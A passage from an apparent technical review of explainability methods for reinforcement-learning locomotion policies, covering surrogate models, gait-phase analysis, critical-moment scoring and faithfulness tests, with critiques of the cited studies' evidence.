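| Policy, u = −0.2x | 1 | 0.9x | about 0.00001 |
| u = −0.09x | 0.70 | 1.01x | 1.35 and growing |
| u = −0.31x | 0.70 | 0.79x | practically 0 |
| Tree, u = ±0.1 | 0.75 | 1.1x ± 0.1 | bouncing between −0.1 and 0.1 |

Two of the surrogates have equal R², but one diverges and the other settles faster than the policy it imitates. The tree fits the policy slightly better than either, but it never settles, and its action changes sign on most steps. A linear regression would recover the policy, u = −0.2x, exactly from these data. The wrong weights in the first two surrogates represent the errors that remain when a surrogate is too simple for the network.

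No fixed R² is high enough to be safe. If the policy had been u = −0.11x, the surrogate u = −0.09x would have an R² of 0.97, but the state would still diverge under it. A high R² is also not necessary for success. For the original policy, the surrogate u = −2x has an R² of −80, yet it gives x′ = −0.9x, so the deviation switches sides at every step but shrinks as fast as it does under the policy itself.

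These differences may not affect the return. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the reward is 1 for every step the body spends between −1 and 1. The policy, the surrogate u = −0.31x and the tree all earn the maximum return, although they produce three different motions. Only u = −0.09x fails, after 70 steps. An analyst should therefore report three findings separately.

| Finding | How to measure it | What it leaves open |
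|---|---|---|
| Action fidelity | Compare actions in the same states | Whether errors build up when the surrogate drives the body |
| Closed-loop fidelity | Let each drive the body from the same start and compare the motion and torques | Whether both rules use the same features |
| Equal return | Compare total reward over many episodes | Whether the motion or the rule is similar |

Closed-loop fidelity is the hardest of the three to measure. In their analysis of noisy data collection, Zhang and colleagues add up the squared differences in states and actions between two runs, and cap each step's contribution so that one bad episode does not dominate the total. This measure can exaggerate the difference between two running gaits. Gaits with strides of 0.40 and 0.41 seconds are nearly identical, but after about eight seconds one body's leg is forward when the other's is back. It is fairer to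 compare the stride time, each joint's range of movement, the lags between joints, and how often each torque changes sign. The analyst can also give both bodies the same push and compare how they recover.

Even perfect closed-loop fidelity does not show that a surrogate uses the same features as the network, because different policies can produce identical rollouts.

### Trees and linear maps on MuJoCo bodies

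The most direct evidence about MuJoCo torques comes from *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024), which introduces INTERPRETER, a method for turning policies into short Python programs. INTERPRETER runs DAgger for ten rounds, adding 10,000 recorded steps and fitting a new tree in each round, then keeps the tree that performs best. The trees can test single features or the difference between any two, which for HalfCheetah adds 136 possible quantities to the original 17.

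With up to 64 nodes, and therefore about 32 leaves, these trees matched the returns of SAC policies on HalfCheetah and Swimmer. A few dozen fixed combinations of torques can therefore make HalfCheetah run as fast as a neural network does. This is less surprising given that bang-bang policies, which always apply full torque in one direction or the other, do well on many similar tasks. A tree with constant outputs loses little if the policy it replaces mostly uses full torque.

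The same method failed on Walker2d and Hopper, possibly because mistakes have worse consequences there. In the standard versions of these two environments, a fall ends the episode, whereas HalfCheetah and Swimmer can continue after almost any error. In the DAgger bound, u is probably much larger for Walker2d and Hopper. Kohler and colleagues did not test this explanation, and suggest only that some of the SAC policies are too complex for trees of this size.

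Their appendix nevertheless reports which features the 16-node trees rely on, and says that control of Hopper is based on torso height. That is plausible for a robot that hops, but trees of this kind could not control Hopper even with 64 nodes, so the finding is very weak evidence about the network that can. A surrogate's features are worth reporting only after the surrogate has passed some test of fidelity.

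The matching returns on HalfCheetah and Swimmer are also limited evidence that the trees explain the network. INTERPRETER picks the best-performing of its ten trees, which is the right way to find a good program, but another tree may move more like the network.

In a much broader 2025 comparison, Kohler and colleagues fitted about 5,000 surrogates to SAC policies for Swimmer, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. The surrogates were linear maps, ordinary and oblique trees with 4 to 128 nodes, and very small neural networks, each trained on 50,000 or 100,000 recorded steps. Surrogates trained with DAgger clearly outperformed those trained by cloning, but on average they still performed worse than the original policies. This average includes some extremely small models, so it is compatible with INTERPRETER's success on two of the bodies.

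The comparison also reports that some fairly interpretable policies "solve" HalfCheetah, but it sets the threshold at a return of 3,000, or about 3 metres per second. Well-trained SAC policies in other studies return about 11,000, so a surrogate could solve the task at little more than a quarter of such a policy's speed, and it would have to be moving quite differently. The linear policies that Mania and colleagues found also passed 3,000 comfortably, although they were not trained to imitate another policy. Swimmer's threshold of 300 is much more demanding, because good policies score only a little above it. Whether a surrogate solves the task is less relevant to explanation than its return as a share of the return of the policy it was fitted to.

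### Surrogates for other robots and games

*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion* (Acero and Li, 2024) gives more detail about action fidelity, though its tasks are outside the MuJoCo locomotion set. Acero and Li trained PPO policies for a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, to walk, trot, pace and bound. They fitted three kinds of surrogate to each gait using only ten minutes of simulated movement. Ordinary DAgger produced unstable gaits, so they let the PPO network take every nth action during data collection and gradually raised n from 1 to 8.

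| Surrogate | R² over the four gaits | Driving the robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (many small trees added together) | 0.95 to 0.99 | Ran for full episodes |
| Additive model with some pairs of features | 0.96 to 0.99 | Ran for full episodes |
| Symbolic formulas | 0.66 to 0.73 | Failed within a couple of gait cycles |

Unlike in the simple example above, surrogates with higher action fidelity also did better in closed loop here. However, the boosted trees earned over 10 per cent more reward than the network when walking and nearly 7 per cent more when bounding, so even surrogates with high R² did not behave exactly like the network.

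Testing the symbolic formulas only while they shared control with the network would have been misleading. In that test, they generally matched the alternatives and sometimes beat them, for example by 12 per cent for pacing when the network took every second action. The network was evidently correcting the formulas' errors before they could build up. The formulas could also contain up to 90 terms, so they would have been hard to read even if they had worked.

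Acero and Li also provide direct evidence that a surrogate can fit well without establishing which features matter to the policy. The boosted trees and the additive models both had an R² above 0.95 and kept the robot moving, but they ranked different features highest. Acero and Li conclude that a feature's importance varies with the type of surrogate. An analyst who had fitted only one type could easily have presented its ranking as a fact about the network.

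These results may not carry over to HalfCheetah, for two reasons. First, the A1's observations include its previous action, which was often the most important feature. Consecutive actions are a fiftieth of a second apart, so some of the high R² may reflect how little actions change between steps. HalfCheetah's observations do not include the previous action. Second, the A1's actions are target positions for the joints rather than torques, and a fast low-level controller moves each joint towards its target. Zhang and colleagues note that such controllers make a system more stable when commands contain errors. A torque that is 10 per cent too large may therefore do more harm than a target position with a similar error.

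The clearest case of equal return with different motion comes from a much simpler MuJoCo task. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, trained a TD3 policy to balance a pole on a cart with a single continuous force. They ran the policy with added noise to record how it recovers from near-failures, and fitted a tree of at most seven levels. The tree could split on the four original features and on one they designed, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity. Splits on the designed feature gave an ordinary tree sloping boundaries like those of an oblique tree.

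The tree balanced the pole for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, matching the network's perfect score. But the network held the pole almost still with smooth, small forces, while the tree rapidly switched the direction of its force and kept the pole swinging between two angles. Like the one-split tree in the simple example, it did this because it could not push gently near the balance point. Al-Tamari and Kadour report a swing of about ±0.5 radians, which cannot be right because their episodes end at 0.209 radians. Their comparison of the two controllers' forces still clearly shows the rapid switching, which they warn could cause severe wear in a real machine.

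The reward in this task is 1 for every step that the pole stays up, so it is the same whether the pole is steady or shaking. HalfCheetah's reward varies with speed but depends little on how the body achieves that speed.

ReShap, the method of Qian and colleagues, is further removed from MuJoCo because it deals with discrete actions. It uses cloning and measures action fidelity as the share of states in which the surrogate and the policy choose the same action. For one DQN policy in a lunar landing game, a decision tree agreed with the policy in 78 per cent of states but earned only 45.6 per cent of its return, while logistic regression agreed in 73 per cent of states and earned 198.4 per cent. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. That is reasonable for choosing a controller, but a surrogate that earns almost twice the policy's return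 is a poor description of that policy.

Linear regression did far worse in the same study, but this is not evidence about how well linear maps fit torques. The method numbered the actions and rounded the regression's output to the nearest number. This imposed an order that commands such as "fire the left engine" don't have, whereas torques are already ordered quantities.

These studies support starting with a linear map, then trying trees of increasing size, and recording all three findings for each. The analyst should report R² separately for each torque, because a good average can hide one badly predicted joint. The test data should come from whole rollouts that were not used to fit the surrogate, since neighbouring steps are nearly duplicates. Errors that cluster at one point in the stride are a reason to fit separate models to its phases, as Yasui and colleagues did with additive models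 for HalfCheetah. If two surrogates pass every test but rely on different features, the data do not show which features the network uses.

### When the surrogate becomes the policy

Sometimes the best use of a good surrogate is to control the robot in place of the network. Acero and Li present their boosted trees and additive models in this way. The readable rules then fully determine every action, rather than approximately explaining another policy, so only the surrogate's own performance matters, not its fidelity to the network.

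Using the surrogate in place of the original policy makes sense when it performs well enough on its own, including after pushes and from unusual starting positions, and when someone needs a readable rule. For example, an engineer can check all 32 leaves of a tree to confirm that none applies full torque to the back thigh when the body is tilted too far. This check establishes a firm limit on the commands, but it does not prove that the robot will stay upright, because that also depends on the physics.

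Readable programs are also easy to repair. In the game Seaquest, the reward encouraged INTERPRETER's program to shoot enemies and neglect the divers it was supposed to rescue. Kohler and colleagues added one rule that sends the submarine to the surface when it is carrying a diver. The share of games in which the program rescued at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent.

Editing the extracted program does not change the network. INTERPRETER's program for Pong sometimes used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's, because the two are 99.9 per cent correlated. After Kohler and colleagues replaced the paddle's height with the ball's, the program worked against an opponent that stops moving after each shot. The network would be just as likely to fail against that opponent as before. The program's use of the paddle also does not establish whether the network relied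 on it, since a tree can pick either of two nearly identical features.

The network should remain the deployed controller when the surrogate loses too much return or makes the motors shake, as the pole-balancing tree did. Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter. That might work, but a filter adds memory and delay, so the analyst would have to test the tree and filter together as a new policy, from the beginning.

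## Explaining behaviour over time: gait phases, critical moments and alternative actions

Most attributions and surrogates ignore the order in which states occur. For example, shuffling the time steps in a recording of HalfCheetah would not change a decision tree fitted to it, even though the shuffled recording would no longer show a running gait. Other methods use the order to divide a run into phases, look for the moments on which the return depends, or search for a sequence of actions that would have produced a higher return.

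### Dividing a run into phases

Yasui and colleagues explain a HalfCheetah gait in detail, phase by phase. They recorded 5,000 states over five episodes of their TD3 policy and analysed them in four steps.

1. They reduced each state from 17 numbers to two with UMAP, an algorithm that places similar states close together on a plane.
2. They grouped nearby points into clusters, and repeated this for every number of clusters from 2 to 20.
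3. For each number of clusters, they counted how often each cluster followed each other one, and kept the version in which the next cluster was most predictable.
4. They treated each cluster as a phase of the gait and fitted a separate readable model to the policy's torques in each phase.

The measure of predictability in the third step is the conditional entropy,

H = − Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j | i) log p(j | i)

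where p(i) is the share of states in cluster i, and p(j | i) is the share of those states that cluster j follows. H is zero if every cluster always leads to the same next one. The lowest value came with ten clusters. Their transition counts give an H of about 0.42, compared with 2.30 if the next cluster were completely random.

| Phase | What the body is doing | Most common next phase | Stays in the same phase | R² of the phase's model |
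|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | in the air, limbs spread | 1 (74%) | 18% | 0.76 |
| 1 | front leg lands | 2 (98%) | 1% | 0.61 |
| 2 | rear leg pulls in | 3 (95%) | 3% | 0.70 |
| 3 | rear leg pulls in | 4 (98%) | under 1% | 0.65 |
| 4 | leans back | 5 (87%) | 0% | 0.72 |
| 5 | rises into the air | 0 (51%) or 6 (45%) | under 1% | 0.90 |
| 6 | in the air, leaning further back | 7 (79%) | 0% | 0.68 |
| 7 | lands on rear leg or both legs | 8 (over 99%) | 0% | 0.68 |
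| 8 | rises again | 9 (92%) | 7% | 0.85 |
| 9 | in the air | 0 (76%) | 15% | 0.82 |

The two dominant cycles are a short one, which runs from phase 0 through phase 5 and back to phase 0, and a long one, which passes through all ten phases. At one control step per phase, they take 0.3 and 0.5 seconds respectively.

In Yasui and colleagues' own counts, only 244 of 4,995 transitions (5 per cent) stay in the same phase, although they describe their clustering as encouraging consecutive states to share a cluster. This is because H rewards a predictable next phase, regardless of how long each phase lasts. If a gait repeated exactly every six control steps, cutting it into six phases of one step each would give a perfect score of zero. The number of phases may therefore depend as much on the control interval as on the gait, and the same motion sampled twice as often might have more of them. In the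 study of human walking, a phase such as "stance" is the whole period in which a foot bears weight, whereas the ten phases here usually last a single control step. Even a controller without sensors could produce them, so they are not evidence that the network keeps track of a phase.

### A readable model for each phase

For the fourth step, Yasui and colleagues used the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model with one curve per feature:

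a = b + f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + … + f₁₇(s₁₇)

Each feature's curve is the sum of many small decision trees that test only that feature, with each new tree correcting part of the remaining error. A feature's credit in a given state is the height of its curve at the feature's value in that state. Yasui and colleagues averaged the absolute values of these credits over each phase and showed the averages as a heat map of 17 features by 6 torques.

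Fitting a separate model to each phase preserves timing that would be lost in an average over the whole run. It also lets a curve slope upwards in one phase and downwards in another, which a single additive model does not allow.

The models explain 61 to 90 per cent of the variation in the torques. Yasui and colleagues attribute the weaker fits to sudden forces when a foot lands, which a smooth additive model cannot capture. They also argue that interpretation does not require exact torques, as long as the model reflects the policy's general tendencies and the features' relative importance.

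That defence would be fair if the models had got the features' relative importance right, but an R² of 0.61 does not show that they did. The policy has no memory, so the 17 features determine every torque exactly, even during an impact. The EBM's error must therefore come from combinations of features, which this additive form leaves out, or from details of the curves that the fitting smoothed away. If combinations account for the error, the features involved could matter much more than the heat map suggests. Even a very close fit would not prove the ranking correct, as the disagreement between Acero and Li's surrogates shows. Yasui and colleagues also mention no separate test data, so the fit to a new run could be worse than these figures.

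### What decides the branch after phase 5

The two cycles fork at phase 5, which led to phase 0 in 276 cases and to phase 6 in 244. Yasui and colleagues sorted the phase 5 states by which phase came next and fitted a new set of EBMs to each group. Pitch velocity, the speed at which the body tips forwards or backwards, contributed noticeably more to the torques in the group that went on to phase 6. They conclude that the policy "dynamically switches its transition destination" according to the body's rotational momentum.

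The evidence doesn't establish this, partly because a larger contribution does not imply a different rule. Suppose a torque equals 0.5 times the pitch velocity in both groups. If the velocity is spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2 radians per second in one group and between −2 and 2 in the other, its average absolute contribution is 0.05 in the first and 0.5 in the second, although the policy responds to pitch velocity in the same way. Each heat map is also scaled to its own minimum and maximum, so a feature can look stronger in one map only because the largest value in that map is smaller.

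Physics could also produce the fork without any decision by the policy. The body leans further back in phase 6 than in phase 0. A body rotating backwards at 2 radians per second will lean about 0.1 radians (6 degrees) further back during one control step unless something stops it. Sorting states by what happened next will therefore tend to pick out pitch velocity, even if the torques in phase 5 make no difference.

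The fork depends on how the states are grouped. TD3's policy and the simulator are both deterministic, so each exact state has only one possible successor. Phase 5 appears to branch because it contains states that differ. With finer clusters, it might split into two phases that each lead to a single next phase, and the fork would move back to phase 4 or earlier. Phase 5 is also not the only way into the longer cycle. Of the 307 counted moves from phases 0–5 into phases 6–9, 60 (about a fifth) start from phase 0, and a rule about phase 5 would not cover them.

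The recordings support the more modest conclusion that this policy runs in short cycles of two main lengths, and that pitch velocity in phase 5 is associated with which length follows. This association suggests a causal hypothesis that is fairly easy to test in the simulator. An experimenter can restore the body to a recorded phase 5 state, change its pitch velocity by an amount that occurs in other phase 5 states, leave everything else unchanged and let the policy continue. If the next phase switches between 0 and 6 as predicted, pitch velocity affects which phase follows.

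Two further runs would separate the policy's effect from that of the physics. The first changes the body's velocity but gives the policy the old reading for that step. If the next phase still switches, the body's momentum is enough to cause the switch. The second leaves the body unchanged but gives the policy a false reading. If the next phase switches here, the policy's response to its pitch sensor is enough to cause it. Since phase 5 usually lasts one control step, that response is usually a single set of six torques. Only a switch in the second run would directly support the idea that the policy determines which phase comes next.

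### Scoring moments by their effect on the return

Phases describe the repeating pattern of a gait. Other methods look for the time steps that most affect the return, so they concern outcomes rather than which sensors the policy uses.

Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE* (2021), trained a model to predict an agent's final reward from a recording of its states and actions. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, summarises each step. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar inputs give similar outputs, then turns each summary into a single number fₜ, using similarities between steps and between whole episodes. The predicted reward is a weighted sum of these numbers,

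w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

and the weight wₜ is the importance of step t. The method needs no access to the policy network.

In its basic form, EDGE uses the same weights for every episode. This suits a game in which roughly the same thing happens at step 30 each time, but in HalfCheetah, step 412 might be a landing in one episode and mid-leap in the next. Guo and colleagues also describe a version with weights that vary by episode, which would suit running better. In both versions, the weights show which steps predict the reward in recorded episodes, and a step can predict the reward without causing it.

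Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, instead experimented on the running agent. They trained a second network, the mask, which at every step either lets the policy act or replaces its action with a random one. The mask is trained to replace as many actions as possible while keeping the expected return the same. A step counts as important if the mask usually lets the policy act. In Pong, for example, the mask makes the agent move at random while the ball is travelling away from it, but lets the policy act when the ball is about to arrive.

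StateMask only needs to query the policy, and its scores come from real interventions in the simulator, which is a considerable improvement on prediction from recordings. However, the scores depend on using a random action as the alternative. For HalfCheetah, this would mean six unrelated torques, each anywhere between full force in one direction and full force in the other. A step therefore counts as critical if a violent disturbance would do harm, even though a small error at the same moment might be harmless. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can overlook steps whose good and bad effects cancel out.

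### How well the scores pass their own tests

The MuJoCo tasks in these studies were two contests between humanoid robots. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker, and Kick-And-Defend is a penalty shoot-out. Neither study tested a single-agent locomotion task such as HalfCheetah or Swimmer.

Guo and colleagues designed a fidelity test that the later studies adapted. The experimenter takes the steps with the highest scores in an episode, finds the longest unbroken run among them, and replays the episode up to the start of that run. The agent then takes random actions until the run ends, after which the policy resumes control. With the sign that StateMask uses, so that higher is better, the score is

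log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

where d is the change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the run and L is the length of the episode. If 10 random steps out of 1,000 change the reward by 5 per cent of the maximum, the score is log 5, or about 1.6.

EDGE scored best in its own study, and StateMask beat EDGE and two critic-based methods in the later one. Both papers present these scores as charts, but they give exact figures for a related test, which measures how much the agent's win rate falls when its actions at the marked steps are replaced with random ones. For EDGE, Guo and colleagues randomised the actions at 30 steps that were important across many episodes. The runner's win rate fell by 35.1 percentage points and the kicker's by 43.5. The falls for the best rival methods were 33.9 and 41.2 points, and EDGE's lead was smaller than the variation between repeats.

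Cheng and colleagues randomised the agent's actions at the 10 per cent of steps each method ranked highest. The runner lost only 2.6 points and the kicker 10.5 under EDGE's ranking, compared with 35.9 and 28.4 under StateMask's. LazyMDP, which ranks steps by how much better the best action is than an average one, did almost as well as StateMask for the kicker, at 28.3, but worse for the runner, at 28.9. Neither table includes a comparison with randomly chosen steps, so it is unclear how much any of the rankings adds to the effect of disturbing the agent.

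Cheng and colleagues offer two other, weaker kinds of evidence. Masking changed the expected return by 2.6 per cent for the runner and 7.8 per cent for the kicker, which they take as a sign that the mask hides only unimportant steps. But a mask that never replaced an action would not change the return, and in these two games the training settings gave no bonus for replacing more actions. They also showed videos of Kick-And-Defend to 41 people, 71 per cent of whom preferred StateMask's choice of moments for a nearly optimal agent. Since the participants chose the explanation that best matched their intuition, this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

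The fidelity test would work poorly on a steady gait. Suppose the critical moment in HalfCheetah is the landing of the front foot, which happens once every eight time steps. The highest-scoring steps would be scattered through the episode, and the longest unbroken run might be a single step, so the test would disturb only one of about 125 landings. A correct explanation could get a poor score because the body recovers from one bad landing.

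*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a slightly different version of this test and included HalfCheetah. The test slides a window of fixed length along the episode, finds the position with the highest average importance, and randomises the actions there. A window of 100 steps covers about a dozen strides of about eight steps each, so in steady running almost every window has the same average. The test can therefore separate the start of a run, or a stumble, from ordinary running, but it can't show whether an explanation has found the right moment within a stride. A better test would randomise actions at the same point in many successive strides and compare the drop in reward with the drop from doing this at every other point.

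RICE also simplifies how the mask is trained. It assumes that a random action is never better on average than the policy's own, so masking cannot raise the expected return. The mask can then be trained to maximise the task reward plus a small bonus for each action it replaces, which cut training time by about 17 per cent. The assumption could fail for a poor policy. For example, when a Swimmer policy has folded the body into a motionless U, a random torque may well be an improvement.

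The two studies disagree about how much the simplification matters. The 2024 study found that both kinds of mask had similar fidelity and beat random choice in all eight of its tasks. The 2023 study had already tried simply maximising the return and found that it gave less faithful explanations of poorly trained agents. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) makes the stronger claim that both methods "crucially rely on the policy being sufficiently developed". The 2023 experiments are some evidence against that as a general rule, because StateMask also had the highest fidelity, among the methods compared, on four half-trained or weaker agents.

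### Does retraining from the marked moments help?

If an explanation identifies the moments that decide success or failure, further training might be most useful there. All three studies tried this.

Guo and colleagues took games that the agent had lost, replayed them with random actions at the marked steps and stored any actions that turned a loss into a win. The agent then used these actions whenever it reached nearly the same state. The runner's win rate rose by 2.9 points and the kicker's by 1.2. When Cheng and colleagues reran this procedure with EDGE's explanations, neither win rate improved. Their own method, which restarts ordinary training from the marked steps, raised the win rates by 2.4 and 1.4 points.

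These gains are small for tests of 500 games, where chance typically moves the score of an agent that wins 70 per cent of its games by about 2 points. The papers report variation of only 0.1 to 0.3 points across their three repeats for these gains, which is hard to explain if each repeat consisted of 500 fresh games. Cheng and colleagues also did not compare their method with the same amount of extra training from the usual start, so the gain may not be due to the marked moments.

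The RICE experiments provide that comparison. RICE starts some training episodes from the most important state of a recorded run and the rest from the usual start. It also adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The table gives the average return before and after further training on four MuJoCo tasks. Returns are negative in Reacher, where a robot arm has to move its fingertip to a target.

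| Task | Before | Ordinary PPO training | StateMask's retraining | RICE, random states | RICE, marked states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |

Restarting from marked states gave the best result in every task, but restarting from randomly chosen visited states achieved 86 to 94 per cent of the same gain, so the explanation contributed little of the improvement. On HalfCheetah, the marked states added 7 to the return, equivalent to running 7 millimetres per second faster. StateMask's retraining, which starts only from marked states, did worse there than ordinary training. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to those states.

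The HalfCheetah policy was also slow. It moved at about 2 metres per second, roughly a fifth of the speed of the TD3 policy that Yasui and colleagues studied. Retraining it with restarts from critical moments left its speed about the same.

The marked states were more useful in some other tasks. In a driving simulator, RICE raised the score from 10.3 to 17.0 with marked states but only to 11.7 with random ones. Cheng and colleagues also report a clear advantage for marked states in versions of HalfCheetah and Hopper that give no reward until the body has travelled a set distance. This fits the idea behind the method, that when success depends on a few moments, it helps to know which they are. In ordinary HalfCheetah, by contrast, every stride earns reward and the strides are much alike.

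Retraining is an indirect test of an explanation. Cheng and colleagues point out that a state can be critical even though the agent already takes the best action there, in which case more practice is of little use. Retraining would then fail even though the explanation was correct. Conversely, a poor explanation might happen to select states from which the agent has a lot to learn.

### Newer ways of finding critical moments

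Work since 2025 has changed how these methods choose critical moments and what they do with them. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language model both to pick the critical states and to set extra rewards for retraining. The full method improved agents more than RICE did, and so did two partial versions. One combined the language model's rewards with StateMask's states, and its advantage over RICE was smaller than the full method's. The other combined the language model's states with RICE's type of exploration reward. Both the states and the rewards therefore seem to have helped. But the language model may pick good places to practise using general knowledge of the task, so its choices need not reflect how this particular policy works.

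*MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends StateMask to several agents that share information about critical states. Its evaluation is hard to interpret because the paper states that a smaller loss of reward after disturbing the marked steps implies a weaker explanation, but later presents smaller losses as evidence of the method's success. A small loss may indicate that a retrained agent is robust, but it can't also be evidence that the explanation found the steps that mattered most.

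SCRIM, the method in *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026), looks better suited to torques. It scores how critical each state in a set of demonstrations is for a policy trained to imitate an expert. The policy stays fixed while an adversary, trained with SAC, learns to make it fail by adding a small, limited disturbance to each action. A critic trained alongside the adversary supplies the scores.

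Applied to HalfCheetah, a method like this would show when a slightly wrong torque matters. Such errors are closer to those a worn motor or an imperfect surrogate would make. The method would also account for small errors building up over many steps. However, the reward for SCRIM's adversary depends only on whether the whole attempt succeeds, so a running task would need a different measure, such as lost return. The result would still show where the policy is vulnerable, but not which features led to its actions.

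### Better actions that the agent could have taken

A counterfactual explanation describes how things would have turned out if something had been different. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, take a recorded stretch of behaviour and look for another sequence of actions, from the same starting state, that would have earned more reward while changing the original actions as little as possible. They measure the size of the change as

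D = Σₜ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ)

where aₜ is the original action, a′ₜ is the alternative and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The main example is controlling blood sugar in a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The state consists of the current glucose level, how fast it is changing and the patient's carbohydrate intake, and the action is a dose of insulin every three minutes. One recorded hour earned a reward of 12.8. The method found a slightly different series of doses that would have earned 13.7 while obeying a rule to give 0.03 units whenever glucose was below 100 milligrams per decilitre.

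The method trains a new TD3 policy to generate alternative sequences, rather than searching for each one separately. The policy is trained to maximise the reward minus a multiple of D, with the penalty applied at the end of each 20-step stretch. A different policy, trained with PPO, produced the original recordings. After training, the TD3 policy generates ten alternatives for each recording in the test set.

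In Lunar Lander, where a rocket has to land gently on a pad, at least one of the ten earned more than the original in 81 per cent of the test cases. Running the original PPO policy again achieved this in 61 per cent. When the experiment covered three strengths of gravity, the figures were 82 and 50 per cent. In diabetes control, the new policy also beat the rerun policy.

Those baseline figures are surprisingly high. The PPO policy for the single-gravity lander was trained for only 3,000 steps, so it probably left plenty of room for improvement. The test sets were also small, with 12 recordings for Lunar Lander and 18 for diabetes control. Dong and colleagues show that the method can find better sequences, but not how often it would do so for a well-trained policy.

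The distance measure would need changing for a running robot. Insulin doses are never negative, but torques repeatedly pass through zero as the legs swing. If δ is tiny, changing a torque from 0.01 to 0.06 adds 5 to D, while changing one from 0.5 to 1 adds only 1, even though the second change affects the body far more. Dividing each difference by the torque's full range would avoid this.

A better sequence of actions shows that the task allowed a higher reward from that state, which is useful to someone who wants to improve the outcome. It does not explain why the original policy chose its own actions. The new policy is a separate network with a different objective, and the method never tests how the original policy would respond to any input. Two policies that produced the same recording for different reasons would therefore get the same counterfactual.

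In Swimmer, for example, if a policy stalls with the body bent into a U, a search of this kind might well find that undulating would have earned more reward over the whole episode. An engineer would learn that the policy is poor, but not which joint angles and velocities lead it to keep the body folded. To find that out, the engineer would have to query the original network, for instance by looking for the smallest change to its observations that makes it output the alternative torques.

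## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the policy

A feature ranking, a tree or a map of gait phases can look convincing even if it doesn't describe the network. An analyst with a simulator and a copy of the policy can check whether it does. The five tests below start with the easiest, and a method that fails an early one is seldom worth pursuing. Nobody appears to have published a randomisation or deletion test of feature attributions on Swimmer or HalfCheetah, so most of the numbers below come from other systems.

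### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness by two conditions. The first, agreement, requires an explanation's scores to predict what happens when someone changes the inputs. If Δ is the observed change in the output and Δ̂ is the change that the scores imply, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance set by the analyst. When they apply this condition, Madsen and colleagues require the analyst to work out Δ̂ without running the model on the altered input. The other condition, validity, requires that the model's training covered changes of this kind.

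Both conditions refer to a stated set of changes, so an explanation is faithful only for those changes. A claim of faithfulness can be checked only if it specifies the changes and the allowed error, as in "correct to within 0.05 of torque when a joint angle changes by up to 0.1 radians."

Madsen and colleagues wrote the definition for language models. They trained their model on text with many words masked, so inputs with missing words resemble its training data. A HalfCheetah policy never receives a state with the front foot's angle missing, so a strict reading of validity would rule out nearly every deletion test on it. A workable substitute is to check whether an altered state resembles states from the policy's training.

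### Planted answers

The first test applies the method to a policy whose correct explanation is already known. A linear HalfCheetah policy of the kind that Mania and colleagues trained works well, because its 102 weights are the correct explanation. The Jacobian should match them exactly. Integrated gradients should credit feature j with wⱼ(sⱼ − s′ⱼ), where wⱼ is its weight and s′ⱼ its baseline value. Shapley values with independent replacement should give the same formula, with the feature's average as the baseline.

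The linear policy should be one that can actually run, so that its gait produces realistic correlations between the features. This test catches coding mistakes well, such as features in the wrong order or a scale applied twice. It can't show how the method handles saturated torques or interactions between features, because a linear policy has neither. To test those, the analyst can set a torque to a known function, such as tanh(5s₁) for saturation or s₁·s₂ for interactions.

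The analyst can also plant an input that the network provably ignores. For HalfCheetah, the analyst adds an eighteenth number to the observation and sets all 256 of that number's first-layer weights to zero. The torques, and therefore the gait, stay exactly the same. This is worth doing twice, once with random noise as the extra input and once with a slightly noisy copy of the body's tilt.

The Jacobian, integrated gradients and independent Shapley values should assign zero attribution to the extra input, apart from sampling error, whether it is noise or a copy. Conditional Shapley values should assign zero to the noise but some to the copy, and a decision tree may also split on the copy. Even when implemented correctly, these last two methods are therefore unsuitable for identifying which sensors the network reads.

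da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey with experiments of its own, built something similar for pole balancing. They added spurious inputs to the pole's four real features and trained one PPO agent that ignores the additions by construction. An ordinary PPO agent learned to use them, and lost 96 to 97 per cent of its performance when conditions changed. Their importance chart gives the first agent's spurious inputs nothing and spreads the second agent's importance over real and spurious inputs alike. That is the right pattern. It is also an easy one to get right for the first agent, since any method that queries a network will find no response to an input that never reaches it. A method can pass this test and still put the 17 live features in the wrong order.

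### Scrambling the network

An explanation of a trained network should change when the training is undone. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this for image classifiers, whose explanations are usually heat maps over the pixels. The test replaces trained weights with random ones, cumulatively through the layers or in one layer at a time, and compares the new maps with the originals. Several popular methods produced much the same map for a randomized network as for a trained one.

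HalfCheetah's policy has three weight matrices, so the cumulative version scrambles W₃ first, then W₂ as well, and finally W₁ too. The analyst should compute every explanation on the states that the trained policy visited. Under a scrambled policy, the cheetah would soon fall over, and the explanation would then change merely because the states had.

The test would catch an error in the same survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues. In another of its experiments, they trained agents on pole balancing and on Lunar Lander, and a separate network to predict the next state s′ from the current state and action. They then defined the importance of feature i as

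average of |∂s′/∂sᵢ|

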